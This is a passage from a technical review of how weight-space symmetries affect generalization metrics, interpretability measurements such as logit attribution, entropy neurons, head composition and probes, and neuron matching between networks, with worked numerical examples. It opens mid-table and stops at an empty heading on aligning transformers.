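| Product of spectral norms | Whole layers | 54.0% | 66.8% |

For ResNet-18 alone, the plain weight norm did much better than two more invariant measures. Cheng and colleagues suggest that gradient descent with weight decay keeps the scales balanced, so little of the variation in the weight norm is arbitrary. But when different architectures are pooled, only the norm of the logits remains reliable.

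The distance over which they measured sharpness often mattered more than anything else. For a ResNet-18 without batch normalization, pairing the weight norm with the ordinary trace gave a contradiction rate of 49.5 percent. Replacing the trace with the rise in loss over a larger distance cut this to 3.4 percent. Both sharpness measures scale each change by the size of the weight, so invariance can't explain the improvement. For one architecture without batch normalization, however, even the norm of the logits combined with sharpness over a larger distance was wrong 31.3 percent of the time.

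Cheng and colleagues also warn that a useful training penalty doesn't necessarily explain why a network does well on new data. Weight decay often improves accuracy on new data, but this doesn't show that networks with smaller weights generally do better, because one can shrink or enlarge the weights without changing the function.

### Spectral measures and the power-law exponent

Another family of scores uses only the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of the weight matrix W. In their theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization, Martin and Mahoney fit a power law to these eigenvalues and use its exponent α to judge quality. They take an exponent between 2 and 6 as a sign that a layer is well trained, a lower exponent as a sign of overfitting, and a higher one as a sign of underfitting. Researchers have since used such scores to choose how much of each layer to prune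 and when to stop training.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, dispute the connection with quality. They begin with an exact theorem for a two-layer ReLU network. Multiplying the first layer by b and dividing the second by b preserves the function and multiplies the first layer's eigenvalues by b². The largest eigenvalue, the sum of the eigenvalues and several scores that combine eigenvalues with α can therefore take arbitrarily large or small values. The theorem doesn't cover α itself. A standard estimate for n eigenvalues is

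α = n/Σᵢ ln(λᵢ/λ_min),

and the factor b² cancels in every ratio λᵢ/λ_min.

It doesn't cancel if the neurons have different factors. Suppose three ReLU neurons each read a different input, so the eigenvalues are the squares of their incoming weights. The outgoing weights change in the opposite direction, so all four versions compute the same function.

| Version | Incoming weights | Eigenvalues | α |
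|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1.2, 1.5 | 1, 1.44, 2.25 | 2.55 |
| Whole layer × 10 | 10, 12, 15 | 100, 144, 225 | 2.55 |
| Third neuron × 2 | 1, 1.2, 3 | 1, 1.44, 9 | 1.17 |
| Third neuron ÷ 1.5 | 1, 1.2, 1 | 1, 1.44, 1 | 8.23 |

Three eigenvalues are far too few for a real fit, but the arithmetic is the same for a large layer. By the theory's ranges, the same function can count as well trained, overfitted or underfitted, depending on how its neurons are scaled. The stable rank, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, behaves the same way. It stays at 2.08 when the whole layer is scaled, but falls to 1.27 when the third neuron is scaled by two.

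The estimate of α can change even more for attention heads. In a model without rotary embeddings, one can usually choose a basis in which the columns of W_Q are orthonormal and adjust W_K to compensate. All the eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_Q are then 1, and the estimate of α becomes infinite. The same can be done to W_V, with or without rotary embeddings. By contrast, reordering neurons or rotating the residual stream does not change the eigenvalues.

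*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* provides a different kind of evidence, because its experiments don't use exact symmetries. Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced one layer of a trained network at a time, either with its values from before training or with new random values. They call a replacement function-preserving if accuracy stays about the same. In 100 small networks for recognizing digits, resetting the fourth layer lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and left 96.8 percent of the predictions unchanged. But the average loss rose by 0.317, so the output probabilities had changed considerably, and the original and reset networks don't belong to the same orbit.

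The experiments still undermine the use of α to certify quality. Many networks kept good accuracy after a reset that moved a layer's α far outside the range from 2 to 6. Replacing a layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to about 10 percent, the level expected from guessing, yet a fair number of those layers had an α near 5. For GPT-2, with each layer randomized ten times, the rank correlation between α and performance was −0.038. Networks trained with α held between 2 and 6, 10 and 12, or 18 and 20 did not differ meaningfully in accuracy, though all of them did worse than networks trained without the constraint.

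This evidence doesn't establish their stronger conclusion, that α can't predict generalization at all. Martin and Mahoney based their case on networks trained in the ordinary way, not on networks with a randomized layer. A correlation could hold among ordinary networks and fail once a layer is randomized, just as the weight norm worked for ResNet-18 but not across architectures. Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute the usual range of α, between 2 and 6, to common initialization schemes, which start layers at values from which training tends to end in that range. Martin and Mahoney don't appear to have published a reply as of October 2026. A fairer test of Martin and Mahoney's claim would compute α from balanced weights, so that equivalent ReLU networks get the same value, and then check whether it ranks ordinary trained networks better than the raw exponent does.

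## Which interpretability measurements change

Interpretability researchers measure a model's weights and activations to work out what its heads and neurons do. Folding or centering the weights changes some of these measurements but not the model's predictions. The table lists common measurements for a LayerNorm model such as GPT-2, assuming the researcher uses the stored weights without correcting them by hand. "Centering along the stream" means subtracting means over the residual coordinates from the weights that read from or write to the residual stream.

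| Measurement | Folding | Centering along the stream | Centering W_U over the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A component's contribution to one logit | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| A component's contribution to a logit difference | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Logit lens probabilities | Same | Same | Same |
| Norm of the residual vector | Same | Changes | Same |
| Cosine between a neuron and a token | Changes | Changes | Changes |
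| Singular values of W_U | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Composition score between two heads | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Correlation between neurons' activations | Same | Same | Same |

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution divides the logits among the embeddings, heads and feed-forward layers whose outputs add up to the final residual vector x. If component c wrote the vector o_c, its contribution to the logits is

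o_c M diag(γ)W_U/σ(x),

where σ(x) keeps its value from the actual run. Adding the contributions of all components, together with the constant βW_U and any unembedding bias, gives the model's logits.

This analysis gives the same number with raw weights as with processed ones, as long as the analyst subtracts the mean from o_c and multiplies by the gain before applying the raw W_U. Folding and centering the reading weights only multiplies the matrices M, diag(γ) and W_U together in advance. According to TransformerLens' documentation, the analysis needs processed weights because raw ones produce "different (wrong) attributions", but the attributions are wrong only if the analyst leaves out one of these factors.

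Suppose a head writes (2, −1, −1) and a neuron writes (−1, 2, −1), so x = (1, 1, −2) and σ(x) = √2. The final gain is (0.5, 2, 1), there is no shift, and the raw unembedding vectors of two tokens differ by (1, 1, 0). The table gives each component's contribution to the logit difference between the two tokens.

| Calculation | Head | Neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folded weights | −0.71 | 2.47 | 1.77 |
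| Raw weights, gain applied by hand | −0.71 | 2.47 | 1.77 |
| Raw weights, gain left out | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The head lowers the first token's logit relative to the second's, but leaving out the gain makes the head and the neuron appear to raise it equally. The mistake is detectable because the contributions then don't sum to the model's actual logit difference, 1.77. Comparing the sum with the model's output is a quick test for any attribution code, though errors can occasionally cancel.

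The test has become more useful since September 2026, when TransformerLens 4.0.0 removed the older loader that folded the gain by default, as Yamagiwa and colleagues note.

Raw and processed weights can also give different attributions that are both correct. Centering W_U over the vocabulary changes a component's contribution to a single logit but not to the difference between two logits, so it is safer to report logit differences.

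Moving the value biases into the output bias subtracts a fixed amount from each head's contribution, even to a logit difference. If that amount is 0.3, a head that contributed 0.5 now contributes 0.2. Both values are correct, but the smaller one better measures what the head does with this particular input.

### The logit lens and residual norms

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual vector at an earlier layer. This shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. The probabilities are the same for raw and processed weights, as long as the raw calculation includes the final gain and shift. Folding doesn't change the residual vector, and centering the writing weights removes only its mean, which the final LayerNorm would remove anyway.

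A token's raw logit can jump between layers just because all the logits rise together, so it's better to plot the centered logit or the log-probability across layers.

Residual norms depend on centering because the squared norm splits into two parts:

‖x‖² = ‖xM‖² + d·mean(x)².

The second part has no effect in a LayerNorm model. The vector (101, 100, 99) has norm 173.2, but the centered vector, (1, 0, −1), has norm 1.41. TransformerLens recommends centered weights for this analysis because the centered norm equals √d·σ(x), and LayerNorm divides by σ(x). One can instead subtract the mean from the raw activations. For an RMSNorm model, the ordinary norm is already the right one.

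Even the centered norm has an arbitrary scale. In a pre-norm model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, doubling the embeddings, every writing matrix and every output bias doubles the residual vector at every layer. Normalization then cancels the doubling, except for the tiny constant under the square root. Folding, centering, balancing and sorting don't fix this scale, so residual norms can be compared between layers of one model (for example, a tenfold increase from layer 2 to layer 10) but not between models. Dividing the embeddings, writing matrices and output biases by the norm of the embedding matrix would fix the scale.

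### Neurons and token directions

A neuron's outgoing weights and a token's unembedding vector are both vectors in the residual stream, so researchers compare them by cosine similarity. A large positive cosine suggests that the neuron promotes the token. A neuron with outgoing weights (2, −1, −1), the direction the head wrote along in the attribution example, has a cosine of 0.29 with the raw token direction (1, 1, 0). Folding the gain changes the token direction to (0.5, 2, 0) and the cosine to −0.20. Centering the direction along the stream as well gives −0.28. The sign changes because the raw cosine weights all coordinates equally, while the model's gain on the second coordinate is four times its gain on the first.

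Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used these cosines to find out what neurons do. They first recorded activations over 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random seeds. They counted a neuron as universal if its best match in the other models correlated with it much more strongly than random mixtures of neurons did. In one of the models, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were universal. Folding and centering don't change any feed-forward activation, so this count would be the same on raw weights.

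The second half of the study does depend on them. Gurnee and colleagues computed each neuron's cosine with every token in the vocabulary and examined the shape of the distribution. A neuron that strongly affects a few tokens and has little effect on the rest produces a distribution with heavy tails, or high kurtosis. They called it a prediction neuron if the tail was on the positive side and a suppression neuron if it was on the negative side. One prediction neuron raised the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.

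In all five models, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last layers. GPT-2 ties its embedding and unembedding, so the researchers repeated the analysis on Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same pattern.

The paper uses standard weight preprocessing, and its formula for the final LayerNorm has no gain or shift, which means that W_U contains the gain. On raw weights, every cosine would be different. How much the pattern across layers would change depends on how uneven the final gain is, so it can't be worked out from the algebra alone. Centering W_U over the vocabulary matters less here, because it subtracts the same number from a neuron's effect on every logit and so leaves the variance, skew and kurtosis of those effects unchanged. The cosines still shift somewhat,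 because centering also changes the norm of each token's vector.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for neurons with large weight norms. They reasoned that weight decay penalizes large weights, so training would keep such neurons only if they did something useful. This argument calls for the raw norms, because weight decay acted on the weights before they were folded. In one model, the neuron with the 15th-largest norm had the smallest variance of effects across the vocabulary. It was in the last layer, where a neuron can affect only the output, yet it barely moved the logits relative to each other.

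### The null space of the unembedding

Neurons of this kind, called entropy neurons, affect the output through the final normalization. They write to directions that W_U maps almost to zero, which makes the residual vector longer. LayerNorm then divides the vector by a larger σ(x), which brings the logits closer together. The model becomes less confident, but its ranking of the tokens changes little. Direct logit attribution misses the effect because it keeps σ(x) fixed.

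Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They folded the normalization parameters into the weights and took the singular value decomposition of W_U. For GPT-2 Small, the singular values fell sharply to almost zero around the 755th of 768, leaving about a dozen directions that hardly affect the logits. The entropy neurons wrote almost entirely to these directions. In Llama 2 7B, the researchers found similar neurons by measuring the share of each neuron's output norm in the 40 weakest of 4,096 directions.

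They also tested the mechanism in a way that doesn't depend on how the weights are processed. They fixed a neuron's activation at its average value and measured how much the loss changed over 25,600 tokens, once with σ(x) allowed to change and once with it held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results didn't differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the effect with σ(x) held constant was only a small fraction of the total effect.

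Identifying neurons that write to the null space of the unembedding from their weights requires the gain γ. If nW_U = 0, the matching vector for the folded matrix diag(γ)W_U is n·diag(γ)⁻¹. In an RMSNorm model with gain (0.5, 2, 1), the raw null direction (1, 1, 0) becomes (2, 0.5, 0). A neuron that writes along (2, 0.5, 0) has no direct effect on the logits, but only 86 percent of its norm would appear to lie in the null space if it were compared with the raw direction.

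The existence of a near-null space is less sensitive to folding than its directions are. Folding multiplies the largest singular value, the second largest, and so on, each by some factor between the smallest and largest absolute gains. If the singular values drop by a factor much larger than the ratio of the largest absolute gain to the smallest, the drop must therefore appear in both the raw and the folded matrix.

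Centering over the vocabulary decides how one classifies a neuron that raises all logits equally. If its outgoing weights v satisfy

vW_U = c𝟏ᵀ,

then the neuron adds c to every logit and softmax cancels it. But the vector c𝟏ᵀ isn't zero. In GPT-2 Small, with 50,257 tokens, raising every logit by 0.1 gives a vector of norm 0.1·√50,257 ≈ 22.4, so an SVD of the uncentered W_U treats v as a direction with a strong effect. Centering subtracts the average effect vū, which is also c, and leaves

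v(W_U − ū𝟏ᵀ) = c𝟏ᵀ − c𝟏ᵀ = 0.

The vector v is in the null space only after centering. The neuron's effects have zero variance across tokens with or without centering, so a search for low variance finds the neuron either way.

Centering W_U along the residual stream subtracts the mean of each column, which makes 𝟏ᵀW_U zero and so adds the all-ones vector to the null space. A neuron that writes only along this vector isn't an entropy neuron, because LayerNorm removes its output before computing σ(x), but it can be mistaken for one because its output weights lie entirely in the null space. Centering the writing weights first avoids this false positive by reducing the neuron's output to zero.

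Neither kind of centering can explain the dozen directions in GPT-2 Small. Each kind subtracts a mean from W_U, a rank-one change that can add at most one singular value below any given threshold. Together they could account for at most two of the small singular values.

### Couplings between heads

An attention head can pass information to a head in a later layer by writing to directions that the later head reads. The usual measure is the composition score. Let A = W_VW_O describe what the first head writes, and B = W_QW_Kᵀ how the second head compares queries and keys. The score for the link into the second head's queries is

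‖AB‖/(‖A‖·‖B‖).

Rescaling the matrices inside a head doesn't change A or B, so this score avoids the problem that affects gradient-based rankings of heads. But the score depends on the gain in front of the second head, which the raw weights don't include.

Yamagiwa and colleagues proposed a different measure, the projection kernel, which depends only on the subspaces that two heads use and not on how strongly they use each direction. Each head in GPT-2 Small writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream and reads its queries from a subspace of the same size. To compare a subspace from one head with a subspace from the other, the kernel adds up the squared cosines of the principal angles between them. The sum is 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal and 64 if they are identical.

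The paper's main results use raw weights. The paper then repeats the analysis of GPT-2 Small after folding and centering, and counts how many of the 20 strongest links of each type remain in the top 20.

| Links into the later head's | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Keys | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Values | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

After the weights of GPT-2 Small are processed, most of the pairs of heads with the strongest composition scores are different, although the model computes the same function. Over all pairs of heads, the correlation between raw and processed values averaged 0.989 across the types of weight pairing for the projection kernel, but was as low as 0.546 for the composition score.

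The projection kernel is still not an invariant. If one head writes along (1, 0) and another reads along (1, 1), their squared cosine is 0.5. With a gain of (1, 10), the second head actually reads along (1, 10), and the squared cosine drops to about 0.01. The close agreement in GPT-2 Small was observed with that model's gains, and a model with less even gains could behave differently. Folding the gain into the weights first takes little work and removes this dependence on the gain.

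Using the projection kernel, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that head 7 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small is a hub, with strong links to many other heads. This head mostly attends to the current token. They also tested whether high scores identify heads that earlier work had linked to a specific task. The area under the precision–recall curve averaged 0.395 for the projection kernel and 0.265 for the composition score. They computed both figures from raw weights, so we can't infer from them how the composition score would do with the gain included.

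*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) extends the composition score to every pair of components that could communicate, including neurons, embeddings and the unembedding. The score, which Wang calls the coupling coefficient, is ‖WR‖/(‖W‖·‖R‖) for a writing matrix W and a reading matrix R. If the relative directions of W and R are random, the expected squared score is 1/d. Wang computed the scores on folded and centered weights for seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Between 70 and 89 percent of head pairs scored more than two standard deviations from chance, some above it and others below.

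The scores also divide GPT-2 Small's heads into communities, one of which contains all five of its known induction heads. Induction heads let a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. Wang froze the outputs of the 30 heads in this community at their average values, which reduced the model's ability to copy repeated random sequences by 94.7 percent. Freezing random sets of 30 heads with the same distribution across layers reduced it by a median of 1.9 percent.

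These couplings would change on raw weights, as the composition score did. Centering the writing weights can also change them. Wang says it doesn't, because the mean has no effect on any folded reader, but that is true only of the numerator, and centering reduces ‖W‖ in the denominator. For example, a writer (4, 1, 1) and a reader (1, 0, −1) have a coupling of 0.50, and centering the writer to (2, −1, −1) raises it to 0.87. Centering multiplies all of a writer's couplings by the same factor, so it can't change which reader couples most strongly to that writer, but it can change how different writers rank. Wang's results are consistent with each other because they all use centered weights, but someone who skips centering will find lower couplings than Wang's.

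Another of Wang's results depends on balancing. To find the directions that matter to the whole model, Wang takes each head's query, key, value and output matrices separately and computes W_QW_Qᵀ and its counterparts. Wang then divides each product by its trace and adds them up, together with the embedding matrices and the unembedding. The leading eigenvectors of the sum are the candidate directions, and the two most closely tied to token position form a plane. Deleting this plane from the residual stream removed 82 to 96 percent of the copying ability in six models.

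But W_QW_Qᵀ depends on the basis used inside the head. A change of basis G turns it into W_QGGᵀW_Qᵀ, so an equivalent network could yield a different plane. In models without rotary embeddings, splitting the singular values of W_QW_Kᵀ evenly between the two matrices solves this, because W_QW_Qᵀ then equals USUᵀ, which is determined by the product W_QW_Kᵀ. The choice of basis doesn't undermine the deletion experiment, which measures the effect of removing a particular plane. However, that plane does more than support copying, since deleting it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats, which is severe general damage in most of the six models.

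### Counting components in activations

Measurements on activations can depend on the basis of the residual stream, which no standard step sets. In August 2026, Karasan showed this for parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many principal components of a dataset stand out from noise. The data form a table with one row per token and one column per residual coordinate. Parallel analysis shuffles each column separately, which destroys the relationships between columns, then computes the variances of the shuffled table's principal components. It keeps the leading components of the real data as long as their variances exceed those of the shuffled data.

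Shuffling a column preserves its distribution of values, so the number of components the method finds can depend on the basis. Suppose two-dimensional activations vary along a single line, with variance 1. If the line is the first coordinate axis, the first column contains all the variance and the second is constant. Shuffling leaves the largest component's variance at 1, so the real component doesn't exceed the shuffled one and the method finds zero components. After a 45-degree rotation, each column has variance ½ and the two are perfectly correlated. The real component still has variance 1, but shuffling breaks the correlation. With many tokens, the largest shuffled component has variance close to ½, so the method finds one component.

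The expected covariance matrix of the shuffled data is the diagonal of the real one. A rotation preserves the eigenvalues of the real covariance matrix but changes its diagonal, so it changes the shuffled baseline without changing anything about the data that matters to the model.

Karasan tested how rotation affects a system that decides whether a retrieved text contains the evidence for an answer. The system uses parallel analysis to choose a subspace of the text's activations, measures how much of the answer's activations lies in it, and compares the result with a threshold. Karasan used five models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and three question-answering datasets, applied five different rotations to each model, and tested all 25 rotated models on every dataset, for 75 comparisons. Every rotation preserved the model's function, and Karasan set the thresholds on the original models.

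In the median comparison, the component count changed for 79 percent of texts and the final decision changed for 26 percent. Most changes in the count were small (the median change was 2, and the original counts were typically around 39), but they pushed many scores across the threshold. Rerunning the analysis on unrotated activations with a new random seed changed only 6 percent of counts in the median case and none of 1,200 decisions, so random shuffling can't account for these changes.

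The full system also divides each column by its standard deviation, another operation that depends on the basis. For the four RMSNorm models, Karasan isolated the effect of shuffling by running a version that only subtracted each column's mean over the tokens. (This centers the activations, not the weights.) Rotation then left the eigenvalues of the real data unchanged, but 1,141 of 1,200 counts still changed.

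Scores built from dot products between activations avoid the problem, because a rotation preserves dot products. One such score keeps the components that explain 90 percent of the variance, and another weights every component by a smooth function of its variance. Neither changed by more than 0.0000001 under any rotation. They also separated texts with evidence from texts without it about as well as the original method, parallel analysis. The median area under the ROC curve (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) was 0.697 and 0.712 for the two scores and 0.703 for parallel analysis.

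A better way of shuffling wouldn't help, because Karasan proves that no comparison dataset built from the activations alone can preserve every column's distribution, rotate with the data and have a different covariance matrix. A rotation can turn any direction into a coordinate axis, so a method that meets the first two conditions must preserve the distribution along every direction. Those distributions determine the dataset up to the order of its rows, and therefore its covariance matrix. The proof requires every rotation to be allowed, as in RMSNorm models. For LayerNorm, Karasan gives a separate example in which the count changes from 0 to 1.

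The rotations in the experiment tend to spread variance evenly over the coordinates, much as quantization tools do, so the rates of disagreement apply best to models processed with such a tool. Two researchers who both use the original weights will get the same count, but that count depends on the basis as well as the model.

### Converting probes, steering vectors and dictionaries

Researchers also fit tools to a model's activations, and a tool fitted to one version of the weights may need converting before it works on another. A linear probe computes xp + b to detect some property, such as whether a sentence is true. A steering vector v changes the model's behaviour when added to the residual vector. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions. Its encoder computes which directions are active, and its decoder adds them up to reconstruct the activation.

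Centering the writing weights changes the residual vector from x to xM. The table gives the conversions for a LayerNorm model.

| Tool | From centered to raw weights | From raw to centered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Replace p by Mp | Exact only if the entries of p sum to zero |
| Steering vector | None needed | None needed |
| Sparse autoencoder | Subtract the mean of x before encoding | Exact only if each encoder column sums to zero |

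The conversion works in one direction because a raw activation contains everything in the centered one. A probe fitted to centered activations computes xMp + b, so Mp gives the same score on raw activations. In the opposite direction, the raw score splits into

xp + b = xMp + b + mean(x)·Σᵢpᵢ,

and the centered model no longer has mean(x). For example, the probe p = (2, 1, 0) gives 12 for the raw activation (5, 2, 2) but only 3 for the centered activation (2, −1, −1). The missing 9 is the mean, 3, times the sum of the probe's entries, 3. If the mean hardly varies between inputs, adding its typical contribution to b is a good approximation. Otherwise one has to refit the probe or keep using the raw weights. Subtracting the mean from activations before fitting prevents the problem, and it loses nothing that the LayerNorm model itself could have used.

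The same loss is worse for a sparse autoencoder, because a shift in the encoder's input can switch a dictionary direction on or off. The decoder works in either version, because the next LayerNorm removes any mean it adds. Steering vectors need no conversion for the same reason. Their norms can still change, so a researcher who sets the steering strength as a fraction of the residual norm should first center both the steering vector and the residual vector.

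Folding affects only tools that work on the output of a normalization layer. A raw model produces x₄ = x₂diag(γ) + β there, and a folded one produces x₂. A probe converts by the same formula as the model's own weights:

p′ = diag(γ)p and b′ = b + βp.

A steering vector v added at this point becomes v·diag(γ)⁻¹, which requires every gain to be nonzero. Moving the value biases subtracts b_V from a head's averaged value vector, so a probe with weights p on that vector needs b_V·p added to its bias.

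Balancing multiplies the activation of channel j in a SwiGLU layer by a factor λⱼ, so the matching entry of a probe must be divided by λⱼ to keep the probe's output the same. Sorting the channels reorders the probe's entries. Rotating the residual stream by Q turns a column vector p into Qᵀp and a row vector v into vQ.

Refitting a tool after folding can give a different result from converting the original. Many fitting methods penalize large entries in p, and folding changes which entries are large. If the gain for one coordinate is 10, a probe on the folded activations needs an entry ten times as large to use that coordinate equally, which makes the squared penalty on that entry a hundred times as large. Probes fitted to the same data before and after folding can therefore give different outputs for individual inputs, even though both versions of the model contain the same information.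 To reproduce a published result, one should convert the original probe.

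## Comparing two networks

Sorting is unreliable for comparing networks trained from different random starts, because their sort keys differ somewhat and neurons in the same position after sorting are mostly unrelated. Researchers therefore usually align one network, B, to the other, A, which only requires a good matching between the neurons of these two networks.

### Matching the neurons of one layer

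Suppose networks A and B each have one hidden layer of d neurons, and every pair of one neuron from A and one from B has a similarity score. Matching each neuron in A to a different neuron in B to maximize the total score is a linear assignment problem. Standard algorithms solve it exactly in time that grows roughly as d³.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, compute the scores from either weights or activations. The weight score is the dot product of two neurons' weight vectors, including incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. Write A₁ and A₂ for A's weight matrices before and after the hidden layer, with the biases as an extra row of A₁, and B₁ and B₂ for those of B. The table of all scores is then

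S = A₁ᵀB₁ + A₂B₂ᵀ.

The assignment with the highest total dot product also gives the smallest distance between the two networks. For any two weight vectors, ‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v, and reordering B doesn't change the sum of the squared norms.

The table gives the scores for three neurons in each network, using only incoming weights.

| | p = (3, 1) | q = (2, −1) | r = (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
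| a = (3, 0) | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| b = (2, 2) | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| c = (−1, 2) | −1 | −4 | 3 |

The best assignment pairs a with q, b with p and c with r, for a total score of 17. It reduces the squared distance between the layers from 11 to 5. Pairing a with p has the highest individual score, but any assignment that includes that pair totals at most 9 + 2 + 3 = 14.

The activation score for two neurons, one from each network, is the dot product of their outputs on the same inputs. Ainsworth and colleagues found that correlations worked equally well. Correlations have the advantage that rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change them.

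Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) compared matching by weights with matching by activations on image classifiers in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*. The two methods worked about equally well for wide, fully trained networks, but activation matching was generally more reliable for other networks. Weight matching failed on networks trained for fewer than about 80 epochs and on heavily pruned ones, even where a good permutation existed. Weight matching relies on large weights, which appear late in training.

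### Unequal scales

Dot products of weights can pair the wrong ReLU neurons if the networks use different scales. Consider two networks with inputs x₁ and x₂:

A: 0.1·ReLU(10x₁) + ReLU(0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂)

B: ReLU(x₁) + 0.1·ReLU(8x₁ + 6x₂)

The two networks compute the same function, and their neurons are already in the same order. But swapping the neurons scores higher than keeping their order (81.81 versus 20.20), because the two large weight vectors, (10, 0) and (8, 6), have a large dot product. After the swap, the networks are 6.36 apart. If we first rescale each neuron to an incoming norm of 1, the two networks become identical, and matching pairs the neurons correctly.

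Averaging the weights requires equal scales even when the partners are right. The average of A and B in their original order is

0.55·ReLU(5.5x₁) + 0.55·ReLU(4.4x₁ + 3.3x₂),

whose output is about three times that of either network.

Pittorino and colleagues therefore normalize both networks before aligning them. In 2022 they tested this on image classifiers trained by three methods, which led to minima of different flatness. They took five pairs of networks for each combination of methods and measured the training error along three paths between them:

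- a straight line between the original weights
- a straight line after alignment
- the shortest path between the normalized and aligned networks that keeps every neuron's incoming norm at 1

Alignment lowered the error along the path the most. Normalization mainly changed the path's shape, so that the error stayed low over a longer stretch near the flatter of the two networks. It also changed the distances between networks. After normalization and alignment, flatter minima were consistently closer to each other than sharper minima were.

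The experiment is better evidence of how scale affects the path than of how it affects which neurons are matched, because the matching for the second path also used cosine similarity, which ignores scale. Removing both symmetries didn't always keep the error low along the path. For VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, the training error still reached about 20 percent between the flattest minima.

### Several hidden layers

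With two hidden layers, the best partners in one layer depend on the order of the other. If P₁ and P₂ reorder B's hidden layers, the total score is

⟨A₁, B₁P₁⟩ + ⟨A₂, P₁ᵀB₂P₂⟩ + ⟨A₃, P₂ᵀB₃⟩,

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The middle term contains both permutations, so one can't choose them separately.

Ainsworth and colleagues prove that maximizing this total is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Their proof starts from the quadratic assignment problem, which is known to be hard and in which a single permutation must rearrange both the rows and the columns of a matrix. Adding a large multiple of the identity to one matrix and subtracting it from the other forces P₁ and P₂ to be equal. A fast method for matching two layers would therefore also solve the quadratic assignment problem. Activation matching avoids this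 difficulty because a neuron's activations don't depend on the order of the neurons in other layers.

Their weight-matching method changes one layer at a time. It holds the other permutations fixed and uses the scores

S = A_kᵀP_{k−1}ᵀB_k + A_{k+1}P_{k+1}ᵀB_{k+1}ᵀ,

which are the one-layer scores with B's neighbouring layers in their current order. The method solves the assignment problem for layer k, goes through the other layers in random order, and repeats until nothing changes. Every change raises the total, and there are finitely many orderings, so the method must stop, though not necessarily at the best one. It took 3 seconds for a network with three layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier. In a few tests on randomly reordered copies of a network, it found the exact permutation after three or four passes.

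Earlier methods made only a single pass, from the first layer to the last. Ainsworth and colleagues give an example in which this fails. With their small constant set to 0.01, the two networks, which have no activation function, are:

| | First weights | Middle weights | Last weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1.01 | 1, 0.01 | 1, 0 | x |
| B | 1, 1.01 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1.01x |

Network A uses the first neuron of each layer, and network B uses the second. Matching the first layer by its incoming weights alone keeps the neurons in order, because that order scores 2.0201 and swapping them scores 2.02. The average of the two networks then outputs only 0.505x. If the matching also accounts for the later weights, it swaps the neurons, and the average outputs 1.005x.

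Ainsworth and colleagues averaged two ResNet50 models trained on ImageNet, a dataset of 1,000 image classes. The averaged model's accuracy was about 7 percent when the method ran for one pass and 51 percent when it ran until it converged.

### What each comparison requires

An alignment that suits one purpose may not suit another.

| Purpose | What the alignment should minimize | What else is needed |
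|---|---|---|
| Measuring weight distance | The distance | The same scaling rule for both networks |
| Measuring the loss between two networks | The loss along the line between them | Equal scales and new batch normalization statistics |
| Averaging weights | The loss of the average | Equal scales and new batch normalization statistics |
| Training a model on many networks' weights | Distances within the whole collection | A common scaling rule |

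Weight matching minimizes only the distance, which is a proxy for the real aim in the second and third rows. It is popular because it's fast and needs no data. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried learning the permutation that gives the averaged network the lowest loss, which worked best but took far more computation.

The averaged network needs new batch normalization statistics, computed by running it on data, because the running means and standard deviations of A and B don't describe its activations.

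### The loss along the line

As t goes from 0 to 1, the weights (1 − t)A + tB change from those of network A to those of network B. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss at these weights exceeds a straight line drawn between the losses of A and B. Two networks are linearly connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most networks trained with stochastic gradient descent are linearly connected once their neurons are in the right order.

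Ainsworth and colleagues provided the first strong evidence in 2022. Alignment removed the barrier between small networks trained on MNIST. It also removed the barrier between two ResNets trained independently on CIFAR-10, which nobody had achieved before, but only when the networks were much wider than usual. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, alignment lowered the barrier by 67 percent.

Other known failures included networks early in training, some unsuitable learning rates, and ConvNeXt, an image architecture with few permutation symmetries. Ainsworth and colleagues couldn't tell whether their search had missed a good permutation for the narrow networks or whether none existed. They note that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width because there are too many permutations to check.

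Two networks with a zero barrier between them can still compute different functions, and the networks between them can differ from both. Ainsworth and colleagues aligned and averaged five MNIST networks with test losses between 0.111 and 0.153. The average had a test loss of 0.073, so its predictions differed from theirs. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 98.3 percent compared with 98.5 to 98.7 percent for the original networks.

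### Aligning transformers

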